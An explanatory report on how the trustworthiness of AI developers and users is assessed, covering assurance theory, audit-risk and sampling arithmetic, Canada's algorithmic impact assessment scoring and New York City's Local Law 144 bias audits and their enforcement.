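# How the trustworthiness of AI organisations is assessed: impact assessments, documentation, certification, stress tests and audits

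## What it means to check whether an organisation can be trusted

Companies that build artificial intelligence, and the businesses and public bodies that use it, make promises about it. They may say that a hiring tool does not discriminate, that the developer tested a chatbot before release, or that no outsider can access the model, the trained software at the core of the product. Most people who depend on these promises cannot check them. Governments, standards bodies and researchers have therefore borrowed checks from other fields, such as accounting and banking. These checks include impact assessments, standard documentation, certificates, stress tests and audits.

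All of these are forms of assurance, which means gathering and reporting evidence so that someone else can rely on a claim. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) explains that the term comes from accountancy. Assurance can cover a system, a process, a document, a product or a whole organisation, but for AI the government narrowed it to the trustworthiness of AI systems, which leaves out a good deal. An assessor can test a model or tool, which is software, and can inspect the rules, roles and records that make up the procedures around it. It is much harder to assess how an organisation will act when keeping a promise goes against its interests, because there is nothing to observe until that happens.

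### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, and whether it is justified depends on the trustworthiness of the person or organisation that receives it. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill complained that public debate focuses on measuring trust and neglects trustworthiness. She cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. Such polls record attitudes to types of people, and these attitudes can be badly wrong in either direction. Professional investors gave billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, while some parents refused a measles vaccine that was safer than the disease.

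O'Neill argues that audit matters to trust only because a good audit can reveal whether trust is deserved. An audit that encourages trust in the untrustworthy is not worth having. She says the evidence is hard to get because the untrustworthy "have to try to mask their untrustworthiness", since an obviously false promise does not work. Some organisations will therefore try to pass an assessment without deserving to, a problem that assessors of bridges do not face.

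No assessor can remove the need for trust altogether. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, one of her Reith Lectures, O'Neill (2002) says, "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust." Auditors check accounts, but then someone has to trust the auditors, and she sees no complete answer to the question of who guards the guardians. An assessment can still raise or lower a reader's confidence, by a little or a lot.

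Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, set out what the property consists of. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. Three characteristics of the other party make it more or less worthy of that:

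- Ability is skill within some specific domain. Someone may be excellent at technical analysis and hopeless with customers.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the party wants to do good to the person trusting it, apart from any profit motive.
- Integrity is adherence to a set of principles that the person trusting finds acceptable. A party that reliably follows the principle of profit at all costs does not qualify, unless the other side accepts that principle.

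Each can vary independently of the others. Their example is a mentor at work. A brilliant and honest mentor who has no attachment to a junior colleague may use what the colleague confides to help the firm at the colleague's expense. A mentor who is kind but inept may damage the colleague's career. They also treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree.

The model of Mayer and colleagues must be applied to AI companies with care, because it concerns one individual's trust in another and its three factors are perceptions. Ability transfers fairly easily, including the point about domains, since skill at training a model is poor evidence of skill at guarding it. Integrity also transfers, as the match between a company's published commitments and its actions. Benevolence is harder to apply, because a company has no feelings towards the public. Perhaps the nearest equivalent is what its managers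 do when its revenue conflicts with the interests of the people relying on it. Organisational trustworthiness, then, is how far others can rely on an organisation to do what it has promised or owes to them, and it includes competence, honesty and steadiness under pressure.

Mayer and colleagues also warn that people often cooperate because someone powerful would punish them otherwise, and that good behaviour in that situation is not a sign of trustworthiness. An assessor's visit to a company that regulators and journalists are watching closely may therefore not show how the company would behave without that scrutiny.

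### Why assess the company and not only its model

Several serious risks lie in how a company operates rather than in its models, so testing only the models, though simpler, would miss them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give three examples: a developer guards a powerful algorithmic secret badly and a foreign adversary steals it; a developer vets its staff poorly and an insider sabotages its safety-critical systems; or a developer quietly abolishes an internal governance mechanism that existed to prevent such things.

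A developer might never sell its strongest model and instead use it in-house, for example to make money on the financial markets. The danger then depends partly on the model and partly on the staff, strategies and other systems around it. The company's conduct also matters when it plans to release a model, because even if a test shows that the model is dangerous, the company decides whether to delay a profitable launch.

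Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with drugs and banking in an argument about regulation, but the comparison also applies to assessment. A manufacturer can rarely do anything to make a drug riskier once it has left the factory, whereas a bank's product can become risky overnight because a process inside the bank failed. They think AI is more like banking, because developers keep changing and monitoring their systems after release and attackers keep finding new ways in.

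Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reach the same view in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes outside audits of frontier AI developers, the companies building general-purpose AI at or near the most capable level. They call the danger an abstraction error, meaning that the auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company, and they describe four ways it can happen.

1. The auditor examines the flagship product, while a riskier version sits elsewhere in the company, e.g. an internal tool with wider permissions.
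2. The auditor tests one configuration, and the company later adds a tool or relaxes a filter.
3. Components that are safe alone become unsafe in combination, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window goes to work inside a system that chains many actions together.
4. The public interface is well defended, and the servers that store the model are not. A thief who copies the model escapes every safeguard on the public product. At least two frontier AI companies have already lost research secrets to theft.

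The agreement between these two works is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because Ball and Ramakrishnan also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. The examples are still sound, regardless of who presents them. However, an assessor can run the same test on a model twice and compare the results, but has no equally definite way to check a "safety culture". Brundage and colleagues concede that company-level assessment is hard to achieve in practice. Their argument supports examining the company in addition to testing its models.

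### The parts of an assurance engagement

Accountants have the most exact vocabulary for this work. Much of it comes from *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for engagements other than audits of past financial statements, and from the framework the board issued with it. Every engagement has a claim, criteria, evidence, an assessor and a user of the assessor's report. Suppose an AI company claims that throughout last year no employee could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without a second person's approval.

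That statement is the claim. Usually the company makes it and the assessor checks it, which accountants call an attestation engagement. In a direct engagement, the assessor, rather than the company, measures and reports the result.

The criteria are the written standard against which the assessor judges the claim. The IAASB wants them to be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable and reliable, meaning that different assessors using them would reach similar results. Users must also be able to see them. "The company handles its models responsibly" is too vague to count as a criterion. The UK government makes the same point about technical standards: "without standards we have advice, not assurance". The choice of criteria can also determine the result. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one assessor might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases.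 O'Neill saw that when officials chose indicators for British schools and hospitals because they were easy to measure, staff worked to the indicators and schools had reason to choose easier exams.

The IAASB generally prefers evidence from outside the organisation to evidence from inside it, direct observation to asking people, and records made at the time to later recollection. In the example, watching the copying system reject an unapproved request is better evidence than an interview with the head of security. Under the board's rules, an assessor cannot give a clean conclusion if the company blocks access to evidence the assessor needs. But the assessor may accept documents as genuine unless there is reason to doubt them, so a careful forgery could go undetected in an engagement that followed every rule.

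The assessor cannot be the party responsible for the matter being examined, or an intended user of the report. The responsible company can still choose and hire the assessor, and this is common enough that accountants have long lists of threats to independence, including self-interest, familiarity and intimidation. The company can also be an intended user of the report, but not the only one, because assurance is meant for someone other than the company.

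### How much a conclusion claims

Assessors give conclusions of two strengths. An assessor giving reasonable assurance states a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects" with a given law. An assessor giving limited assurance reports only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the entity has not complied. This conclusion is weaker because the assessor does less work. They might mostly ask questions and compare figures, and investigate further only if they find something suspicious.

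Limited assurance uses the same criteria as reasonable assurance and the same threshold for which errors matter, but the assessor checks less thoroughly. The IAASB lets limited assurance range from just above "clearly more than inconsequential" to just below reasonable, so it requires the assessor to summarise the work done. An assessor who cannot find enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason. Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, because assessors test samples and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The IAASB has kept the distinction in its newer sustainability standard, ISSA 5000, and issued separate extracts for each kind of assurance, according to Acts Online's *IAASB Releases ISSA 5000 Extracts for Sustainability Assurance* (2025). Brundage and colleagues have proposed a four-step scale for AI companies,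 the AI Assurance Levels, with limited assurance at the bottom.

An assessor can examine a safeguard's design or its operation. To test design effectiveness, the assessor checks whether the two-person rule would stop a rogue employee if everyone applied it as written. The design fails if one administrator can approve on behalf of both people, however diligent the staff are. To test operating effectiveness, the assessor checks whether staff applied the rule every time throughout the year. Even a well-designed rule fails this test if engineers switch it off before a deadline.

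An assessor can examine the design of a safeguard that does not exist yet, but can examine its operation only after it has been in use. Accordingly, the IAASB's table of possible subjects for assurance includes an example about the design of future controls but none about their future operation. Assessors ordinarily limit a conclusion about a process to the period they examined, and do not conclude whether the process will keep working. This severely limits what they can say about an organisation's promises, which concern the future, so readers of the report must judge for themselves whether the organisation will keep them.

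In an audit, someone other than the person who made a claim examines it against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Certification is a statement by an outside body that an organisation or product meets a named standard. It usually rests on an audit, but the public may see only the certificate, not the findings. Accreditation is official recognition that a certifier or auditor is competent to do its work. It is not evidence about any particular client. For AI, Brundage and colleagues want both an accreditation programme for auditors and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with power to revoke accreditation. O'Neill's question about who guards the guards would then apply to that non-profit too.

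### Three calculations

Simple arithmetic helps show how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. The inputs below are illustrative and don't come from any real company.

Financial auditors plan their work with the audit risk model. Audit risk (AR) is the chance that a claim is materially wrong and the auditor passes it anyway. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets auditing standards in the United States, makes reducing this risk to a suitably low level the auditor's objective in PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010). Three things must go wrong together. The claim is open to error in the first place (inherent risk, IR), the company's own controls do not catch the error (control risk, CR), and the auditor's procedures miss it too (detection risk, DR). The first two multiply to give the risk of a material misstatement, as TSCPA's *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and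 Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement* sets out for American accountants, and the full model is

AR = IR × CR × DR.

If inherent risk is 0.8, control risk (CR) is 0.5 and the target audit risk is 0.05, then detection risk (DR) is 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125, so the auditor's procedures may miss at most one in eight of the errors that get past the company. Under PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 8*, an earlier version of the same rules, an auditor who relies on the company's controls to set CR below the maximum of 1 needs evidence from testing them. Without those tests, CR is 1 and DR may be at most 0.0625, or one in sixteen. The same limit applies if managers are deceiving the auditor, because controls that managers run are unlikely to detect their own deception.

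The formula is only as reliable as the guesses that go into it. An auditor who put inherent risk at 0.1 and left control risk at 0.5 would reach the 0.05 target with a detection risk of 1, which means doing no testing. The IAASB describes weighing these risks as professional judgment, not precise measurement. The guesses are presumably worse in a young field like AI, where assessors have few past failures to learn from.

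An auditor can check the two-person rule by drawing copying events at random from the year's log. If a share p of all events lacked approval, the chance that n random events would all show approval is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5% and n = 59, this is about 0.048, so 59 approved events rule out a failure rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence. If one event lacked approval, the auditor would need a sample of 93 with no second failure to rule out the same rate. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 events, all approved. The acceptable rate depends on the harm a failure could cause. For late expense claims, 5% may be tolerable, but a thief needs to copy the weights only once, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean ten unapproved copies in a log of 10,000.

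The calculation also depends on the auditor picking the items, the log being complete, and the auditor recognising failures. If the company chooses which items to show, even 2,995 clean items prove little. Sampling also provides little evidence about rare events. If a company makes eight major release decisions in a year and follows its own policy in all eight, the same formula rules out only failure rates above about 31%. Decisions in which safety conflicts with a great deal of money are rarer still, so sampling provides even less evidence about them, although they are the ones people most want to know about.

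The last calculation asks whether a check separates good organisations from bad ones. The likelihood ratio is how much more often a trustworthy organisation passes than an untrustworthy one, and the rule for using it is

odds after a pass = odds before × likelihood ratio.

How strongly a pass indicates trustworthiness depends on the ratio between the pass rates of trustworthy and untrustworthy organisations. Suppose an organisation is equally likely to be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and that 95% of trustworthy organisations pass a check, as do 80% of untrustworthy ones. The ratio is about 1.19, and a pass raises confidence that the organisation is trustworthy from 50% to only 54%. If only 20% of untrustworthy organisations pass, the ratio is 4.75 and confidence rises to 83%. This illustrates O'Neill's point about masking, because anything that helps an untrustworthy organisation look good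 moves the ratio towards 1, where a pass provides no evidence of trustworthiness.

Failing the weak check is stronger evidence than passing it. 5% of trustworthy organisations and 20% of untrustworthy ones fail, so a failure cuts confidence that an organisation is trustworthy from 50% to 20%. A check can therefore be worth running for the few untrustworthy organisations it catches, even if passing it is almost no evidence of trustworthiness. It would take about nine passes on the weak check to match one pass on the strong check, and only if the nine were independent. They would not be independent if they all relied on the same company documents.

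### What to ask of any method

The same few questions can therefore be asked about every method, whatever it is called. Does the assessor examine a model, the procedures around it, or what the organisation did when keeping a promise put it at a disadvantage? Who is the assessor, who chose and paid them, and does anyone check their work? What evidence did they see, and did they select it themselves or take what the organisation offered?

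According to O'Neill, accountability is meant to give organisations a reason to behave well and to give the public evidence for deciding whom to trust. These purposes can conflict. Brundage and colleagues expect AI auditors to work closely with the companies they audit and to let them fix problems before publication. This is good for safety, but careless and careful companies may then publish similar reports, and a reader who sees only the final version cannot tell which of them needed the auditor to point out the problem.

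## Canada's algorithmic impact assessment

An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured forecast of whom an automated system may affect and how badly. The organisation that plans to use the system usually writes it, so it is a self-assessment rather than an audit. The idea comes from environmental law. Since 1970, US federal agencies have had to describe the likely environmental effects of a major project before approving it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that this law forbids only uninformed decisions, so an agency that has honestly described the damage may approve even an unwise project. Canada's version, in force since April 2019, goes further by scoring a department's answers to a questionnaire and using the score to determine which safeguards the department must adopt.

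### Which systems need one, and who fills it in

The obligation comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. (The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that sets rules for running the federal government, and the secretariat is its staff.) The directive covers any technology that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them. Such decisions affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as granting a visa or refusing a benefit. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system is still covered when an official makes the final decision. A tool that filters job applicants' résumés needs an assessment, but a chatbot that directs people to government websites does not.

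About 97 federal institutions count as departments under the directive. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces or national security systems. It also exempts systems that a department built or bought before April 2020, unless the department has significantly modified them since.

The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme is responsible for the assessment, but in practice a project team fills in an online questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* currently advises departments to assemble people who know the clients, the business process, the data and the system's design. The team should also consult privacy officials, lawyers and diversity specialists. It completes the form at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, to confirm that the answers match what it built. The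 department publishes the second version on the government's open data portal. The team should have supporting documents ready in case someone asks for them, but the tool's instructions do not require it to submit them with the form.

### From answers to a level

The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk points are spread unevenly:

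| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project (reasons for automating, clients, legal authority) | 10 | 22 |
| System (capabilities, who built it, who answers for it) | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm (whether it is explainable, whether it learns in use) | 9 | 15 |
| Decision (what kind it is) | 1 | 8 |
| Impact (on rights, health, income and so on) | 20 | 52 |
| Data (personal information, security, accuracy) | 16 | 55 |

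The raw score is the sum of the risk points, and dividing it by 169 gives a percentage. If the team earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77), the raw score falls by 15%. Below that threshold, mitigation does not affect the score.

A system with 91 of the 169 possible risk points scores 54%, which is in level III. If it also has 62 mitigation points, 15% is deducted from its raw score, which falls to 77.35, or 46%, in level II. With 61 mitigation points, it would stay in level III. The deduction can lower any system between 51% and about 59% from level III to level II, and any between 76% and about 88% from level IV to level III.

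The level matters because more duties apply at higher levels. These are the main ones in the directive's April 2023 text:

| Level | Score | Peer review | Notice to clients | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | None | May be automatic | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | One expert | Plain-language notice | May be automatic | None |
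| III, high | 51–75% | One expert | Notice and a published description of the system | A human | Deputy head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | Two experts | Notice and a published description of the system | A human | Treasury Board |

At every impact level, the department must publish the assessment and tell clients how they can challenge a decision. The government amended the directive in June 2025. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) had proposed keeping the number of reviewers and the rule on human decisions, but removing the exemption from notice at level I.

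The system whose score fell from 54% to 46% still needs one expert reviewer, but a human no longer has to make the final decision, and the deputy head no longer has to approve the system. A department can therefore avoid the requirement for a human decision-maker by scoring well on other safeguards, such as data quality and privacy, which may not be an adequate substitute.

A team that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it is unsure about, but for risk questions, not knowing the answer lowers the risk score. If the team with 91 points could not answer questions worth seven of those points, the system would score 84, or 49.7%, and fall into level II with no added safeguards.

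The weights are also debatable. A system that scored all 52 impact points and none in other areas would score 31% overall, which is level II, although a real system with such grave effects would presumably score points in other areas too. Consultation is worth only 10 mitigation points, so a department that earned none of them could still earn the other 67, or 87% of the total, and claim the deduction.

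### One assessment: sorting visa applications

Canada's immigration department uses a model to sort overseas applications for temporary resident visas by risk, which affects how officers handle them. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's published assessment and a peer review of the system with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

Many of the questions have fixed answers, such as whether a system affects access to services, relies on sensitive personal data or has legally significant results. For visa triage, the department could hardly have answered no to any of these three, but it could point to officers who remain involved in decisions and to ways of seeking redress. The result was level II, moderate impact. At that level, the directive requires a notice telling applicants about the automation, and a review by one qualified expert, which the department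 must publish at least in summary. The National Research Council did the review, which the directive allows even though the council is itself a federal body.

Das and colleagues found that applicants' accounts differed from the documents. The department emphasised transparency, but applicants could not see how it reached its decisions and tried to work out the logic by comparing cases. The department presented the procedure as uniform, while applicants' experience varied with their position in the international system of travel and visas. The assessment also did not adequately capture the effects of waiting and uncertainty. Its questionnaire covers how long the effects of a decision last, but not how long someone waits for the decision.

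Reddit users are not a random sample of applicants, and people whose visas were delayed or refused probably have more reason to post. The study therefore cannot show how common these experiences are, or how much of the delay the model caused. It is better evidence that a department can answer every question and still leave out something important to the people affected.

The answers also vary in how much they commit the department to. Another published assessment, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model used on Employment Insurance claims, includes a question about how the department will keep the system to its stated purpose. The answer begins with the importance of "strict adherence" to the Treasury Board's guidelines, which are the same rules that required the department to complete the assessment. It then describes random manual checks by staff of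 claims for which the model predicts no change in benefit. This part is more useful because an auditor could later ask for the records of those checks.

### How many assessments there are

By August 2024 departments had published 22 assessments, nearly half of them from the immigration department, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024). They have since published others, including one in Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026) on an assistant that searches pay policies for the staff who handle public servants' pay.

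The number of AI systems in the federal government is much larger. The government published its first AI register on 28 November 2025 (Government of Canada, *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, 2025). Das, Tessono and colleagues analysed all 409 entries, from 42 institutions, in *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026). 22 is about 5% of 409, but this is not a compliance rate because the two counts are fifteen months apart, 44% of the registered systems were still in development, and many need no assessment. For instance, the register includes the Canada Revenue Agency's fraud detection system, although the directive does not cover the agency.

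The fact that departments use 86% of the systems internally does not excuse the gap, because officials also use the visa model internally and it still needed an assessment. Calculating a compliance rate would require the number of registered systems that fall under the directive, and none of the register fields that Das and colleagues list records this.

The register is not an independent check either. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials compiled it from existing sources, including the published assessments, access to information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. A system with no existing records could be missing from both lists. The entries also lack detail. Das and colleagues found that they rarely describe how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures, and that many do not mention uncertainty. In its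 *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* (2026), the government promises a second version by the end of 2026, with information on how departments trained their models and what they do about bias.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) also aimed to "increase and verify" compliance. The secretariat proposed that the responsible assistant deputy minister approve each assessment and sign a report confirming that the system meets the directive, and that the secretariat publish an annual summary of these reports. The June 2025 amendments made senior officials more accountable, and the current instructions call for approval of the assessment. Having to sign gives a senior official a reason to read the form, but the department is still vouching for its own system. Neither the review nor the two studies by Das and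 colleagues tested published answers against the systems they describe, so the accuracy of the answers remains uncertain.

### Who decides which harms count

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst, in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), writes that an impact assessment should make the people who build a system think about its effects while they can still change the design, and should leave a record that outsiders can learn from.

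There is a little experimental evidence on the first purpose. In the classroom study *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), 38 university students played roles such as product manager and completed one of three existing assessment forms for an imaginary generative AI system. The exercise seemed to change how they saw the risks and the responsibility of AI experts, although the study also found weaknesses that several of the forms shared. The effect on a real project team could be smaller, because students have no launch date or budget to protect. The visa study is an example of the record's value, since Das and colleagues could criticise what the department left out because it had published its reasoning.

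The main criticism concerns who has the power to define harm, which Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues examine in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021). An impact is what an assessor records or measures in place of a harm to a person, so somebody has to choose which impacts stand for which harms. If the organisation that runs the system chooses, it will tend to pick impacts it already knows how to measure and manage, and others will then hold it accountable only for those. In Canada the secretariat writes the questions and the department answers them, so the people subject to the decisions control neither the questions nor the answers.

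Selbst also worries that companies tend to absorb a new legal duty into their routines for limiting liability, and may end up keeping good records without changing their products. He still favours requiring assessments, because the records can help the public and lawmakers write better rules later, even where the early thinking was perfunctory.

One reply to the criticism is to let affected people help define the impacts. The Canadian form has four questions on consultation, but they carry so little weight that they give organisations only a weak incentive to consult. Visa applicants are a hard case because they live abroad and have little say in Canadian politics. An organisation that runs a consultation also usually decides whom to invite, so it keeps some control over how the impacts are defined.

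Another response is outside review. A peer reviewer examines the system before it goes into use, and the department must publish at least a summary of the review. Under the wording proposed in 2024, reviewers would examine the assessment as well as the system. This seems the more practical response, because an expert needs only a paragraph to point out a missing harm, and a department that ignores the point must do so in public. But the department selects its own reviewers, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, and at levels II and III they may come from elsewhere in the same government.

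### The European and international versions

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for many of the uses of AI that the Act classes as high-risk. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using the system, the organisation must describe how and how often it will use it, which groups it may affect, how it could harm them, how humans will oversee it and what happens if things go wrong. The organisation must then notify a regulator of the results. The assessment has no scores or levels, so an organisation cannot reduce its duties by collecting points, and a worrying answer does not automatically require a second reviewer or a human decision-maker. The requirement was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers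 agreed in 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027, so there is no record of compliance yet to compare with Canada's.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42005:2025 gives voluntary guidance on when to assess an AI system's effects on individuals, groups and society, whom to involve and what to record. Organisations cannot be certified against it because it sets no requirements, but it can help them carry out the impact assessments that ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable standard, requires. An organisation that follows the guidance still chooses which harms to consider.

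### The department behind the form

Publishing an assessment is weak evidence of care, because careless departments must publish theirs too. A missing assessment is therefore more informative than a published one. Specific answers are stronger evidence than publication alone. A department that names its tests and describes its spot checks has at least thought about the system, and has given outsiders something to hold it to.

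The best evidence that the assessment made a difference would be a design change that it prompted. Readers could look for such changes by comparing the form the team completed at the start with the one it completed before launch, but the department has to publish only the later form.

The promises a department makes in the form can become harder to keep later. If a backlog builds up in a level III programme, where an official must make every final decision, managers can hire more staff, let people wait longer, or allow officials to approve the system's recommendations without really reading them. The assessment is finished before then, so it can't show which option they chose. Records of how long officials spend on each case and how often they overrule the system would be much better evidence. The 2024 proposals would have departments document such overrides, along with clients' complaints.

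## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have an outsider measure how a hiring tool has treated men and women and people of different races, whereas Canadian departments assess their own systems. The city wrote the formula for the measurement, and the employer must publish the result. The city council passed the law in 2021, and the city began to enforce it on 5 July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

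### What the law requires

The law covers tools that use machine learning or similar statistical methods to score, rank, classify or recommend people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. It applies at every stage, so it covers a program that picks résumés for interview even if a manager makes the final choice. It does not cover programs that look for people who have not yet applied.

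The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and a great deal depends on this condition. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined it in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool meets the condition if the employer does any of the following:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
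- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds, including a person's judgment.

New York City requires a bias audit of a hiring tool only if the tool's score counts for more than any other criterion or can overrule the others. The law therefore applies to a company that gives a résumé-scoring program a weight of 40%, and an interview and a written test 30% each. Another company using the same program needs no audit if it weights all three equally and never lets the score overrule the rest. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reviews the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the condition because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and it stayed.

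An employer may use a covered tool only if the tool has been audited within the past year. The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city does not approve or list auditors. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website with the audit's date, the source of the data, and the number of people and results for each group. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. The employer need not offer an alternative process, but if it does, the notice must explain how to request it.

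New York City's *§ 20-872 Penalties* sets fines of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, as is each missing notice. A company that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe $546,500, plus any fines for missing notices.

### The impact ratio

The number at the centre of the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group.

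If 100 women and 100 men apply, and the tool advances 28 of the women and 40 of the men, the selection rates are 28% and 40%. The women's impact ratio is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb long used in US employment practice, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning of possible discrimination, and the employer should be able to justify the difference in selection rates. This tool would have had to advance 32 women to reach 0.80. The ratio alone neither proves illegal discrimination nor rules it out.

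Local Law 144 adopts the formula but sets no minimum ratio. DCWP's official Q&A, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), states that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer can publish a ratio of 0.70, or 0.30, and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, some of which contain very few people. In the city's worked example of a résumé screener, the only ratio below 0.80 is for Native American or Alaska Native women. The tool selected 7 of the 17, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rule lets an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. These women are 0.7% of the applicants in the example, so the auditor could omit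 the only ratio below 0.80. The summary would still have to give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the missing ratio.

Many tools score candidates but do not select them. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median, which can hide a large difference among the top scorers. If 250 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women score above the median, the ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 50 highest scorers, and 40 of them are men, it selects 8% of the men and 2% of the women, a ratio of 0.25.

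### Why a missing audit could not count as a breach

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined compliance among 391 employers. In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as determined job seekers, spending up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for audits and notices. Most of the employers came from a list of firms that had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices across the full sample. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted a report.

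The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a report might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law does not cover the tool it uses, might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have an audit and be hiding it, or have posted it where nobody would look. Some of these are breaches and others are legal, but outsiders cannot tell which explanation applies to a given employer. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that visibly comply but not those that fail to comply. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

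The same difficulty can arise wherever an organisation decides for itself whether a rule covers it. In New York, coverage depends on how much weight recruiters gave a score, which only the employer knows. Canada's directive leaves less room for this because it covers any system that helps an official decide, however much the official relies on it. Wright and colleagues suggest that New York similarly cover any tool that reduces an applicant's data to a score or ranking, whatever the employer claims to do with it.

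The reports that the study found were suspiciously good. The 13 that remained after removing duplicates contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine of these were below 0.80. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.80 before the students began, though it may have stopped using the tool. Employers have a motive to withhold bad results, because a low ratio could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more than the city's fines. The auditors' recollections are weak evidence, but selective publication seems a more likely explanation for the good results than most tools being fair.

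### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial watchdog, published an audit of how DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The fullest account is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for a consulting firm that sells bias audits. The state's auditors interviewed officials at three city agencies, read DCWP's procedures and made test complaints by telephone. They also re-examined 32 companies whose published bias audits DCWP had already reviewed.

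DCWP had found one problem among the 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential ones, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These potential problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. DCWP did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though both were available to it. Of the test calls to the city's 311 line, 75% never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

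The 32 companies came from the Cornell research and a similar collection by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), so all of them had published something. DCWP missed problems even among these companies, and it rarely looked for employers that had published nothing. Wright and colleagues thought that the law gave it no power to look for them, but the Comptroller concluded that it did. DCWP relied on complaints instead, and received two in two years, according to the company blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Few complaints are to be expected, because an applicant who gets no notice may not know that a tool was used.

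DCWP replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because most of the test complaints failed to reach the agency. DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better, consult technical experts, check that audits are renewed each year and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It refused to research why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violators without relying on them. It would not commit to investigating all the potential violations, though it might look at some.

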